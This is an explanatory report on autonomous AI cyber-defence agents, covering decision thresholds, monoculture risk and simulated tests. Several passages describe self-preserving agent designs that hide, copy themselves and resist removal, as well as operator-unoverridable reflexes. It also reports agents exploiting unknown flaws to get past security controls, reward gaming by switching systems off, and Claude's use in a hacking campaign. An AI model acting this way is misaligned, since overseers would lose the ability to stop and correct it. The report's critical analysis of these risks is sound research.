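# Autonomous AI Security Systems at Scale: Technical Risks, Accountability and Dependence

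## What autonomous security systems do and how they came to act alone

An autonomous security agent is software that detects a threat to a computer system, chooses a response and carries it out without a person approving it. The response may be small, such as refusing one network connection, or large, such as cutting a server off from everything that depends on it. Large organisations usually have a security operations centre, a team that watches their systems and responds to attacks. Autonomous agents do part of that team's work, at any hour and much faster than people can.

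A 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute in London found that people use "autonomous cyber defense" to mean markedly different things. They disagree about which tasks the software does, where it may operate, how much it may do on its own authority and what is left to people.

The case for such agents starts with response speed. On the evening before Russian troops entered Ukraine in February 2022, Russia launched a wave of attacks with HermeticWiper, a malicious program that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Engineers analysed the code within hours and gave other defenders the means to recognise it, but the program was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war. CSET considers the episode typical because AI had been used to detect attacks, while the response still depended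 on people. It is weaker evidence that an agent would have done better, since the attackers were already inside the networks when anyone noticed them.

### One intrusion, from alert to recovery

In a hypothetical case, a server that holds a wholesaler's orders starts reading thousands of files at 3 a.m. and sending data to a foreign address it has never contacted before. Monitoring software raises an alert. An alert means only that some activity matched a suspicious pattern, which is not enough to establish that an attack is under way.

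So the agent gathers evidence. It pulls the login records and finds that the activity runs under the backup software's account, that the login came from a laptop, and that the laptop's owner has been on leave for a week. The foreign address is not on any list of known criminal infrastructure. One program on the server is unfamiliar.

The software now has to classify the activity, and the evidence fits two explanations. An intruder may be copying the order records using a stolen password for the backup account. Or an administrator may have moved the nightly backup to a new provider on Friday, from a borrowed laptop, without telling anyone. If the administrator did it, the alert is a false positive, a harmless event that the software treats as an attack.

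Suppose the agent concludes that the activity is an intruder's. It disconnects the server and disables the account. These steps are called containment because they limit an attack. They stop any theft, but they also stop the orders, so by 5 a.m. the warehouse has nothing to pack. During recovery, the agent deletes the unfamiliar program, changes passwords, restores altered files from a clean copy, reconnects the server and watches whether the activity returns. A mistaken deletion may be permanent. Someone who notices a mistaken disconnection can reverse it in minutes, but the warehouse will still have lost a morning's work.

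A person can enter this sequence at different points. Under human approval, the agent prepares the disconnection and waits for consent. The analyst on call has to wake up, read the evidence and decide while the copying continues. Under human supervision, the agent disconnects the server at once, and a person may intervene or review the decision afterwards. How much the supervisor can do depends on how soon they look. An analyst watching the screen at 3.01 can reverse a mistaken disconnection before anyone notices, while one who reads the log at nine can only work out what went wrong and change the settings for next time.

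An organisation can choose a different arrangement for each step in the sequence. It can let the agent collect evidence freely, let it isolate a single laptop under supervision, and require approval before it touches a server on which the warehouse depends. These actions differ in reach, meaning how many systems and people each can affect. CSET suggests a similar scale, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, in which the agent's freedom would depend on how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do. CSET concedes that an agent loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step, but human defenders rarely have full freedom to act either. Speed is also not always worth the risk. Some decisions can stay at human pace because large files take time to upload and automated attackers sometimes go slowly to avoid detection.

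Supervision also has technical requirements. The experts CSET interviewed wanted the agent to log its decisions and reasons, give operators enough current information to follow events, and let them redirect or stop it.

### Four kinds of system by what they may change

A **playbook** is a fixed sequence of responses that a security team writes in advance and software runs when a set condition is met. If the condition is that someone uses a backup account from an unknown foreign address outside working hours, the software disables the account, even if there is an innocent explanation. It can take only the actions in the playbook. Because a person chose those actions beforehand, a playbook barely counts as an agent, but it does act at any hour without asking for approval. Vendors sell the software that runs playbooks as security orchestration, automation and response.

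A **reinforcement-learning defender** learns its responses by trial and error in a simulated network. A program scores each outcome with a number, the reward, and training adjusts the defender so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Its designers fix the set of possible actions before training starts. In the second CAGE Challenge, a public competition for such defenders, there were 158 actions for monitoring the network, cleaning infected machines and setting up decoys across thirteen simulated computers. The winning entry considered only 36 of them. Real networks offer far more actions because every setting on every device is a potential action. CSET calculates that ten computers with ten programs each and ten security settings per program already give a thousand. In 2023, it was still unclear how to add a computer to the network protected by a trained defender. The reward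 can also encourage harmful behaviour, because a defender scored only on keeping malicious software off every system can succeed by turning every system off.

A **language-model agent** uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read the evidence, plan and use tools. In the wholesaler's case, it might search the company's messages for a mention of a new backup provider, then write a short script to inspect the unfamiliar program, although nobody listed either step beforehand. Its tools and permissions limit what it can do, so an agent with an administrator's password can change whatever an administrator can. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, explains why builders want this flexibility. Reinforcement-learning defenders are good at fast tactical choices,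 such as picking a containment action or adjusting a firewall rule, but struggle when a task needs context or the network is unfamiliar. Language models bring broad knowledge from their training on internet text.

**Agents that find and repair software flaws** work before any intrusion and change the program itself. OpenAI's Aardvark, which Dotterrer and colleagues describe, reads source code, checks new changes for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit), tests a suspected flaw in an isolated environment and writes a patch to correct it. Such a system acts alone if no developer has to accept the patch before it is installed. A patch that goes straight into a software library included in thousands of products has a much greater reach than disconnecting one server.

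Builders can combine these kinds. For example, a language model may choose which playbook to run, but the playbook still limits what can change.

### Watchers and doers

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls most security software a "watcher" that monitors traffic, checks files, recognises suspicious patterns and issues alerts. He describes an agent that is instead a "doer", which plans a response, carries it out and then helps the system recover. Kott admits that the distinction is not sharp, since everyday tools also stop suspicious connections and quarantine files. But these tools rarely weigh options, plan a response of several steps or repair the damage, so people do those jobs.

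Kott's doer comes out of a NATO research project. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, a document they revised in 2019, drew up a common plan of parts, so that agents from different countries could work together. The plan has five functions:

1. *Sensing and world state identification.* The agent collects data about its surroundings and itself and compares the picture with patterns it knows. A problematic pattern, such as a server under an intruder's control, sets off the planning.
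2. *Planning and action selection.* A planner proposes one or more responses from a repertoire. A selector then checks them against the agent's goals and constraints, strikes out steps that do not fit and adds precautions.
3. *Collaboration and negotiation.* Where necessary, the agent asks other agents or a command centre for information and settles a joint plan with them.
4. *Action execution.* The agent carries out the steps in order and checks whether each one finished and what effect it had. Any status other than "done" leads to an adjustment.
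5. *Learning and knowledge improvement.* The agent compares its results with its goals and updates its knowledge.

When there is no time for such deliberation, Kott expects the agent to fall back on simple rules that tie a condition to an action, much as a playbook does.

The plan's assumptions come from war. Kott and colleagues imagined an enemy infecting the computers of a single vehicle, ship or drone and jamming its communications. No expert is aboard and none can connect from outside, so an agent that waited for approval might never get it. A company with an analyst on call can ask for approval, so the case for autonomy there rests on Kott's other premises, that skilled defenders are scarce and that some attacks move too fast for them.

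The same goes for the risk of harm. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent may "break" the computer it defends, disable important software or corrupt data. They would allow destructive actions only on the agent's own computer, under rules of engagement. They weigh the remaining risk against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. For the wholesaler, inaction would risk only the theft of some order records.

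Kott thinks a human supervisor is unlikely to catch the agent's mistakes as they happen. He compares the situation to a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps into the road. The passenger has driven less since buying the car and will probably do worse than the software. He thinks people are even less able to step in during network defence, because the events are too many and too brief for them to follow. He recommends that supervisors leave the running response alone and, at their own pace, change the agent's goals and constraints or give it more examples to learn from.

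This argument relies on an analogy, without measurements, and fits some errors better than others. People can't react as fast as software when seconds matter, but reconnecting the wholesaler's server requires knowledge rather than speed. The administrator knows that somebody moved the backup on Friday, and the agent may not. CSET takes a milder position than Kott and expects people to guide and adjust some systems throughout an engagement.

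### From automatic blocking to agentic AI

For decades, software has blocked network traffic without human approval. Firewalls admit or refuse connections according to rules, and intrusion prevention systems went further by trying to recognise and stop attacks in the traffic. In February 2007, the US standards institute called intrusion detection and prevention systems an essential part of security at nearly every organisation (NIST, 2007). Vendors had sold prevention systems as an answer to false positives, but TaoSecurity's blog post *Comment on Draft NIST Publications* (2006) objected that they use the same inspection logic as detection systems. If that is right, they make the same mistakes, but a false positive now turns away a customer instead of wasting an analyst's time.

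DARPA, the research agency of the US military, started its *Cyber Grand Challenge* with over 100 teams and brought seven to a final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Without human control, their machines had to find and patch flaws in software they had never seen, and exploit the same flaws in their opponents' systems. The scoring rewarded machines for keeping the software working as well as for protecting it, so they could not win by switching everything off. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Mike Walker, who ran the programme, claimed a "clear proof of principle" for defence at machine speed.

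The winner, Mayhem, took $2 million even though it crashed more than halfway through, as Zurier reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (2016). It then entered the contest for human teams at DEF CON, a hacker convention held alongside. Walker had told the public through DARPA (2016) not to expect a good finish, and Mayhem came last, though it was ahead of some human teams for a time. Later assessments are less favorable than Walker's. CSET observes that the machines used almost no machine learning and that people had prescribed most of the techniques, which made the machines "not particularly autonomous". Dotterrer and colleagues say the methods were too specific to the competition's file formats and types of flaw to work on ordinary software.

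The NATO project began in the same year and ran until 2020. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018) describes the project's October 2017 workshop in Prague, where participants discussed partially autonomous agents that would patrol a network and react far faster than people. In 2019 Kott and colleagues still knew of no agent with the capabilities they wanted.

In 2023, CSET and the Alan Turing Institute also concluded, after two literature reviews and 23 interviews, that no autonomous cyber defence system was in operational use and that the ambition could "only be realized years into the future". They required a system to compose its own courses of action and make high-stakes decisions without prior approval. No firewall does this, which explains the apparent conflict with NIST's remark about nearly every organisation in 2007. The forecast was also based largely on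 reinforcement learning, then the leading approach. It has held up fairly well for reinforcement-learning defenders, given the weaknesses that Dotterrer and colleagues still list in 2026. But it did not cover agents that run on language models, which those researchers now call the predominant autonomous systems in the field.

The White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on 6 March, promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI", meaning AI systems that plan and act with little or no human direction, for network "defense and disruption". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets this sentence as a shift in policy, from treating AI as a security tool to treating agents as instruments in their own right. One sentence is weak evidence for a shift that large. The strategy has no rule on which actions an agent may take without approval. Five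 days after its release, the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that an action plan promised by the National Cyber Director had apparently not appeared.

A more concrete step came in June with an executive order. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it directs officials to make AI security tools easier to obtain for government at every level and for providers of essential services, including small banks, rural hospitals and local utilities. It also sets up a clearinghouse, voluntary for industry, to find and repair software flaws at scale. Small hospitals and utilities are probably among the organisations least able to keep an analyst on duty overnight, so the choice between approval and supervision will be hardest for them.

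### What current models can do

Much of the evidence about current models' skill comes from offensive tasks. According to Just Security, the AI security firm Irregular found that leading models scored near zero on expert-level offensive tasks until mid-2025 and reached 60 per cent by late autumn. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level of its own cyber-risk scale, which covers models that could write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or give real help with stealthy intrusions. Models released since may well do better.

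A case outside the laboratory came in September 2025, when Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, detected a hacking campaign against roughly thirty targets and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Just Security's account of Anthropic's findings, the attackers used Claude to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. Dotterrer and colleagues note that the model's reasoning failed in places and that it used freely available testing tools, but it still broke into several networks at once.

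Defenders can use many of the same abilities. Agents now search larger bodies of code for flaws than the machines of 2016 could, with less human oversight, and they write patches for what they find. Investigating and containing an intrusion in a live network is harder, because a defensive agent that fails may shut down something its own organisation needs, while an attacking agent can fail against most of its targets and still succeed somewhere. Dotterrer and colleagues judge that both offensive and defensive agents still fall short of what real operations demand, though this is informed opinion from a structured discussion among experts, not a test result. They suggest that defence is likely to lag because one person with little infrastructure can launch an attacking agent, whereas a defensive agent needs integration with an organisation's systems, validation, and coordination among the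 people who depend on those systems.

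## Theory: when acting without review is rational, and how errors spread

A defensive agent can shut down something its own organisation needs, so its owner has to explain why it should act before a person reviews the action. Theory can show which conditions make that reasonable and how one agent's mistake might spread to all the others, but not how often those conditions hold. Most of the numbers in such arguments are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

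### Why there may be nobody to ask

Kott calls autonomy a "necessity, not luxury" because there are too few experts, attacks are too fast for people, and an enemy may have cut communications. He expects the shortage of experts to grow with the number of systems worth attacking. Some of these systems, such as self-driving cars, have no defender nearby because their makers designed them to run without people. If a criminal takes control of a car at high speed or a plane in the air, a useful response may have to come within seconds or less. Defenders may not know of the attack, because malicious software can send false data to the centre that monitors the computer.

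Kott concedes that a competent monitoring centre may defend better than an agent. But when the centre can't respond in time, the agent only has to be better than no defence at all. Kott therefore wants both, with a clear protocol for passing responsibility between them.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts it would take to review the false alarms from a single detection tool. He assumed a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a figure from 2011, and a tool that wrongly flags 0.37 per cent of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The tool would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can review twelve an hour, so every shift would need almost 37,000 analysts.

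Nobody runs a security operations centre like this. Erbacher cites a survey in which 37 per cent of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. His calculation is better evidence that the detection tools raise too many false alarms than that there is a labour shortage of that size. It is also a problem for supporters of autonomy, because an agent that acted on every alarm in his calculation would take 443,000 wrong actions an hour.

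### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

Suppose the agent has one possible action, disconnecting a server, and must decide at once. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is a real attack, *H* the harm that disconnection averts if it is, and *C* the cost of disconnecting the server for nothing. Acting has an expected benefit of *p* × *H* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The benefit is larger when

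*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

The threshold is one half if a mistake does as much harm as an attack, and low if it does much less.

To estimate *p*, the agent needs to know how rare attacks are. A network might have 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them malicious. If a detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it raises 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they consider how good the detector is but forget how rare attacks are, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. Overall accuracy is also misleading. This detector classifies 99.9 per cent of events correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would score 99.99 per cent. Erbacher considers accuracy irrelevant in security for this reason.

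Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of which came from intrusions. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off.

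Software doesn't start ignoring alarms when most of them are false, and this changes the conclusion. Suppose a needless disconnection costs $10,000 and a justified one averts $490,000 of harm. The threshold for acting is then 10,000 / 500,000, or 2 per cent. If 9 per cent of alarms are real, the agent should act on every alarm, even though about ten of every eleven actions will be wrong, because the average gain is about $35,000 per action. With these figures, even Axelsson's detector, for which only 2 per cent of alarms are real, roughly breaks even.

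This result is fragile because it depends on how common attacks are. If malicious events fall from 100 a day to 10 and the detector stays equally good, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real, and acting on them loses money. An agent that estimated the share of real alarms during a month with many attacks may be wrong once attacks become rarer. Attackers can also interfere with the estimate. Someone who learns which events trigger a disconnection can imitate them and cause the defender to disconnect its own server.

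The agent may also have options between acting and ignoring the alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that responding to every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes detection useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies". A short wait can be worthwhile if it brings more evidence. If a second detector with the same error rates flags the same event, and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability of an attack rises from 9 to about 99 per cent. Independence is hard to meet, though, because some harmless events, such as a backup that moved to a new provider on Friday, would look odd to almost any detector.

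The agent can also ask an analyst, who we assume is always right but takes time to answer. If *D* is the harm an attacker does during the wait, and we ignore the analyst's pay, asking is better than acting at once when *p* × *D* is less than (1 − *p*) × *C*. In the example, this holds when *D* is below about $101,000, roughly a fifth of the total harm.

Kott's premises are reasons to act without asking. A fast attack raises *D*. With too few analysts, nobody answers, since 1,100 alarms a day would take about 92 hours of work at Erbacher's rate. A cut connection makes asking impossible. But a company should ask if it has somebody awake and the intruder needs all night to copy the files.

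### Costs that fall on other people

The $10,000 covers only the organisation's own loss and leaves out externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the decision. Suppose the server handles payments for several thousand shops, and a morning without it costs the shops and the owner $10 million altogether. Counting all these losses raises the threshold to 10,000,000 / 10,490,000, or about 95 per cent. If 9 per cent of alarms are real, disconnecting the server on an alarm will, on average, gain the owner $35,000 but cost the owner and shops together about $9 million.

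This can happen even when the owner is careful. The owner applies the right rule to the costs it pays, and only something like legal liability would make it count other people's costs. Outsiders also gain from good defence, because an intruder who controls the payments server could go on to attack the shops, so *H* should include the losses they avoid. But *H* would have to exceed about $101 million to justify action at 9 per cent.

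Blowers, Harney and Wehner, three contributors to *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, assess an agent's risk by its impact, meaning the unintended harm that the affected systems can do, and its reach. For an autonomous weapon, impact is the damage it causes and reach is its range. They say reach should never exceed what the mission needs, but admit that this is much harder to apply to a network, where reach may extend to every connected device. Physical isolation doesn't reliably limit reach either. The Stuxnet worm, which its makers built for one target, got out and had effects elsewhere. Impact and reach both enter the decision rule through *C*, and an organisation will often know little about either once the effects leave its own systems.

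In *Autonomous Cyberdefense Introduces Risk*, Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) accept the case for autonomy but warn that an agent's actions may cause functional, safety, security, ethical or moral harm. They look for remedies in the agent's training, feedback to its algorithms and explicit constraints on those algorithms.

A constraint might forbid the agent from shutting down a pipeline that heats a town in winter, whatever evidence it has of unauthorised access. This is equivalent to setting *C* so high that no realistic probability justifies the action. The constraint protects only against harms that somebody anticipated, but it means the agent doesn't need to estimate the town's losses during an attack.

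### Ten thousand agents

Suppose 10,000 organisations each run an agent, and each agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of wrongly shutting its organisation down. If the errors are independent, an average of one organisation shuts down per day. Five or more shut down on the same day about once every nine months, and ten or more about once every 25,000 years.

Now suppose that all the agents share a component, and that whatever makes one fail makes them all fail. This is the extreme case of common-cause failure. The average is still one shutdown a day, but all 10,000 organisations now shut down on the same day, about once every 27 years. Real populations fall between fully independent and fully shared failure, because only part of each agent's risk is shared.

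| | Independent errors | One tenth of the risk shared | Fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shutdowns a day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 10,000 stop together | practically never | about once in 274 years | about once in 27 years |
| Average daily harm, if harm grows with the square of the number stopped | 2 | about 1,000 | 10,000 |

The unit and formula in the last row are arbitrary, but harm probably does grow faster than the number of organisations affected. When one hospital's computers stop, ambulances can drive to the next hospital and the supplier can send its best engineers, but neither is possible when every hospital's computers stop.

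Experience gives little warning of the shared failure. Over five years, 10,000 agents with independent errors would produce about 1,800 shutdowns. If the errors had a fully shared cause, there would be an 83 per cent chance of no shutdowns in that time. A buyer comparing 1,800 shutdowns with none would choose the agents with the shared cause.

The risk from shared software flaws predates AI security systems. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day. It could spread so widely because many of them ran versions of the same Unix software. Security engineers call such a population a monoculture. A shared flaw can also cause widespread failures without an attacker, as the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 demonstrated.

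Algorithmic monoculture is the equivalent for decisions, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising it in 2021. In their analysis, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the failures coincide. Applied to defence, their theorem shows only that it is possible for 10,000 organisations to each correctly buy the agent with the fewest errors and together create the 27-year disaster.

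### Do different models make different mistakes?

The natural remedy is for organisations to use different models, but its success depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Researchers have measured this overlap for language models, though in forecasting, exams and hiring rather than in security.

Extra copies of the same model add very little independent information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on the same model answered 50 forecasting questions. Ten honest agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this effective number is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With the paper's correlation of about 0.68, ten thousand agents would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent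 forecasters. A market of ten agents got 67.6 per cent of the questions right, against 70.2 per cent for a single agent, a difference well within the margin of error.

Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Having the same developer raised agreement by only two percentage points on the first leaderboard and about seven on the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers and designs. This limits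 the benefit of diversity among defensive agents, because buyers want accurate models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher overlap on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These figures probably overstate how much the models' flaws overlap. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who sensibly give a 60 per cent chance to something that doesn't happen have the same error without sharing a flaw. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data, as the paper acknowledges.

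*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a more general objection, that excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose two detectors are each right in 75 per cent of cases. Half the cases are easy, and both detectors always get them right. The other half are hard, and each detector has a 50 per cent chance of being right, independently of the other. They will be right together or wrong together 75 per cent of the time, whereas the simple formula for independence predicts 62.5 per cent. The difficulty of the cases explains the whole gap, though it could be mistaken for monoculture. Exam questions have the same problem, because examiners deliberately include tempting wrong answers.

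Detectors can fail together because they share a model or because an event is hard for all of them to classify. Either cause can take down an organisation's server, but buying from different suppliers reduces only the errors that come from a shared model. If a harmless software update looks like an attack to every detector on the market, the systems of every supplier's customers may still stop at once.

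Overlapping errors also weaken the obvious technical safeguard, having agents check one another. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* suggests running three implementations and letting the majority choose each action. If each wrongly orders a shutdown in 1 per cent of cases, and their errors are independent, the majority does so in only 0.03 per cent. If half of each implementation's errors come from a cause shared by all three, the figure is about 0.5 per cent, some seventeen times higher. Kim and colleagues found a related failure when they used one model to mark other models' answers. It overrated weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

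The same people may also be wrongly flagged everywhere. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each chose a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with an expected 0.3 per cent if each firm had picked its interviewees at random. Some of those rejected may have been weak candidates. But a traveller whose logins look suspicious for innocent reasons could similarly lose access to a bank, an employer and an airline on the same day.

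Diversity could still help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research on model multiplicity, which finds that equally accurate models often disagree about individual cases. Buyers could look for models that disagree in useful ways, but they would have to test for this, because a different brand name is weak evidence that a model will behave differently.

### The case for a shared supplier

A common supplier that sees a new attack at one customer can also protect the other 9,999 within minutes. HermeticWiper went on disabling Ukrainian computers for weeks after engineers had analysed it in 2022, and a widely shared agent might have shortened that period. A large supplier can afford better testing as well. If that testing cuts the chance of a wrongful shutdown to a fifth of its earlier level, the average falls from one shutdown a day to one every five days, and the joint failure happens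 once in 137 years.

That is a serious reply, and it may well be right about the average. But there could still be a day when everything stops, and the channel that delivers good countermeasures in minutes can spread a faulty one just as fast. So a lot depends on how the supplier releases its updates.

Suppose an attack is breaking into 100 organisations every hour, and the supplier has a countermeasure that might itself cause a shutdown. The supplier can send it to all customers at once, or to 100 first and the other 9,900 an hour later. Waiting allows about 99 more break-ins but prevents 9,900 shutdowns if the countermeasure is faulty. If a break-in and a shutdown cost the same, the supplier should wait if it thinks the chance of a fault is above 1 per cent. With the earlier figures of $490,000 for a break-in and $10,000 for a shutdown, it should wait only if the chance is above 49 per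 cent. If outsiders' losses raise the cost of a shutdown to $10 million, it should wait if the chance is above about 0.05 per cent. A supplier that counts only its customers' direct losses will therefore release too quickly.

### Agents that react to one another

Agents can also cause each other's errors without sharing anything. Blowers, Harney and Wehner imagine a set of network gateways, each of which has learned to slow down when traffic from one source suddenly rises. This is sensible for one gateway, but in an emergency all the gateways see a surge and slow down, exactly when people most need the network. They recommend that agents vary in their decision logic, as people do. They add that such adaptive systems tend to work well while resources are plentiful but fail catastrophically under stress.

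A wrong block is worse when the response to it looks like an attack. Say the wholesaler's agent wrongly blocks a delivery company. The delivery company's software keeps trying to reconnect, thousands of times a minute, and its agent mistakes the failed connections for an attack and blocks somebody else. Let *g* be the average number of further wrong blocks that each wrong block causes. Nobody has measured *g* for real defensive agents. If it is below one, a single mistake leads to 1 / (1 − *g*) blocks in total, which is two when *g* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. If *g* is above one, the mistakes can multiply until nothing is left to block. If *g* were two and each round took ten seconds, 10,000 organisations would be involved in a little over two minutes.

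Financial markets had an episode of this type on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the two federal market regulators, this "flash crash" began when an automated program set out to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading algorithms bought the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange's safeguard halted trading for five seconds. Some economists dispute how much the selling program contributed to the crash.

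The analogy with network defence is imperfect. A cascade should be harder to start among defensive agents than among traders, because traders all watch the same prices, whereas each agent sees only the traffic that reaches it. But it could also be harder to stop. The exchange could halt everyone at once and later cancel the most absurd trades, whereas no one can pause every organisation's agent or recover the morning's work the warehouse lost.

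Feedback becomes most dangerous when defenders act inside other people's networks. Governments already do this. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists penetrating rivals' networks among their defensive roles, both to warn of attacks and to disrupt them, sometimes before they happen. If one country's agent wrongly concludes that a rival is about to attack and disables one of the rival's servers, the rival's agent detects a genuine intrusion. If the rival's agent strikes back, the first agent gets the evidence of hostility it lacked. The exchange can escalate even if both agents perform well after the first false alarm. A counterstrike could also hit a hospital if the attacker is working through the hospital's hijacked computers.

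It is unclear how likely this is. Lohn assesses 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog collected. They include the ideas that such conflict may invite escalation and miscalculation, and that attacks are difficult to attribute quickly or exactly, but also that cyber conflict has not yet escalated beyond cyberspace. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and uncertain.

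Blowers, Harney and Wehner consider how agents guarding a resource might respond when an adversary probes the area. The agents could do nothing and keep their position secret, respond with minimal force, or respond with full force. People choose by judging the situation, and Blowers and colleagues think giving agents such judgement needs basic research. Kott's rule avoids the problem by confining destructive actions to the agent's own computer, so the agent cannot damage the attacker's computers. The White House's March 2026 strategy promises agents for "disruption", which appears to go further than Kott's rule allows.

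### Stealth, self-preservation and the off switch

An intruder who expects an agent on a computer will try to find and destroy it first. Kott therefore wants the agent to defend itself and to use camouflage and deception to keep itself and its actions as undetectable as possible. In exceptional cases, it may move or copy itself to another friendly computer. Kott argues that this does not make it a virus, because it would spread only under explicit conditions and only to machines that cooperate. But an owner trying to remove the agent would face some of the same difficulties as the intruder.

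Kott answers that the agent must not deceive its operators or friendly agents, and that it should report to them on request when conditions allow. If necessary for safety, the agent should contact a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode or destroy itself.

These requirements assume that the agent can tell an operator from an intruder, which it often can't. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password can send a valid order to stop. If the agent obeys such orders, the intruder can switch off the defence, but if it refuses them, the real administrator can't switch it off either. A more sophisticated agent could treat the order as evidence to weigh with the rest, but it would then be deciding whether its owner may stop it.

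The workshop report *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* includes proposals that would loosen control over an agent and others that would tighten it. One describes reflex routines that the operator presumably can't override, and that the agent may not report while its side is restricting radio transmissions. Another would isolate the agent's ethical rules and make the agent destroy itself if they change. This guards against an agent that an enemy has corrupted, but it also lets an enemy who can't outwit the agent destroy it by tampering with the rules.

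Engineers can reduce the conflict by making the off switch require something a stolen password can't provide, such as a physical key or a second person's consent. They can also make the agent's authority expire, so that a disconnection ends after an hour unless somebody renews it. Expiry fails in the situation Kott worries about most, because an intruder who cuts communications also prevents the renewal. This may rule out expiry on a drone behind enemy lines, but in a staffed office somebody can walk to the server room, so the case for an agent that hides and resists removal is weak there.

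Agents can be hard to stop even if no one designed them to survive. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects companies to let language-model agents repair failing systems, and expects the agents to usually succeed. Hochstein predicts that a failure will eventually be too complicated for the agents and that their repairs will make it worse. People will then join late and face the original fault, the effects of the failed repairs and agents that are still attempting repairs.

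This is a prediction, and Hochstein writes about system reliability rather than defence against intruders. But he has a recent reason to doubt that agents will stop and call for help. In the incident that affected OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security controls and continue their task. Hochstein says people would find it unreasonable for a colleague to work this way.

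## Controlled tests of defensive agents

Whether a defensive agent should act without asking a human depends on how often it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by attacking a test network. They know everything the attacker did, so they can count the agent's mistakes, and they can repeat the attack against another defender or with no defender. But most test networks are small or simulated, and most of the attackers follow a script.

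### Games against a scripted attacker

Researchers usually compare reinforcement-learning defenders in CybORG, a program that simulates an attack on a network as a turn-based game. All the CAGE challenges use it. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first two, in which one defender guards a small company network. In the third, several defenders guard a network of drones, and in the fourth, a team of defenders guards a company network.

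Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond CAGE* the rules of the second challenge, in which their entry came second. Each turn, the defender receives a string of ones and zeros, with a fixed group of digits for each computer. It can then wait, monitor the whole network, analyse one computer, remove a malicious program, restore a computer to a clean state or set up a decoy. Simulated users cause false alarms. The defender loses points every turn for the access the attacker has gained, and also for each restoration, so a perfect defence scores zero.

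Over the full set of games, a defender that did nothing lost 3,112 points. A simple rule that only restored computers lost 824, Wolk and colleagues' best defender lost 57, and the winner lost 55. A defender that had perfect alerts and knew the attacker's strategy also lost about 55, so the best defenders had little room to improve in this game.

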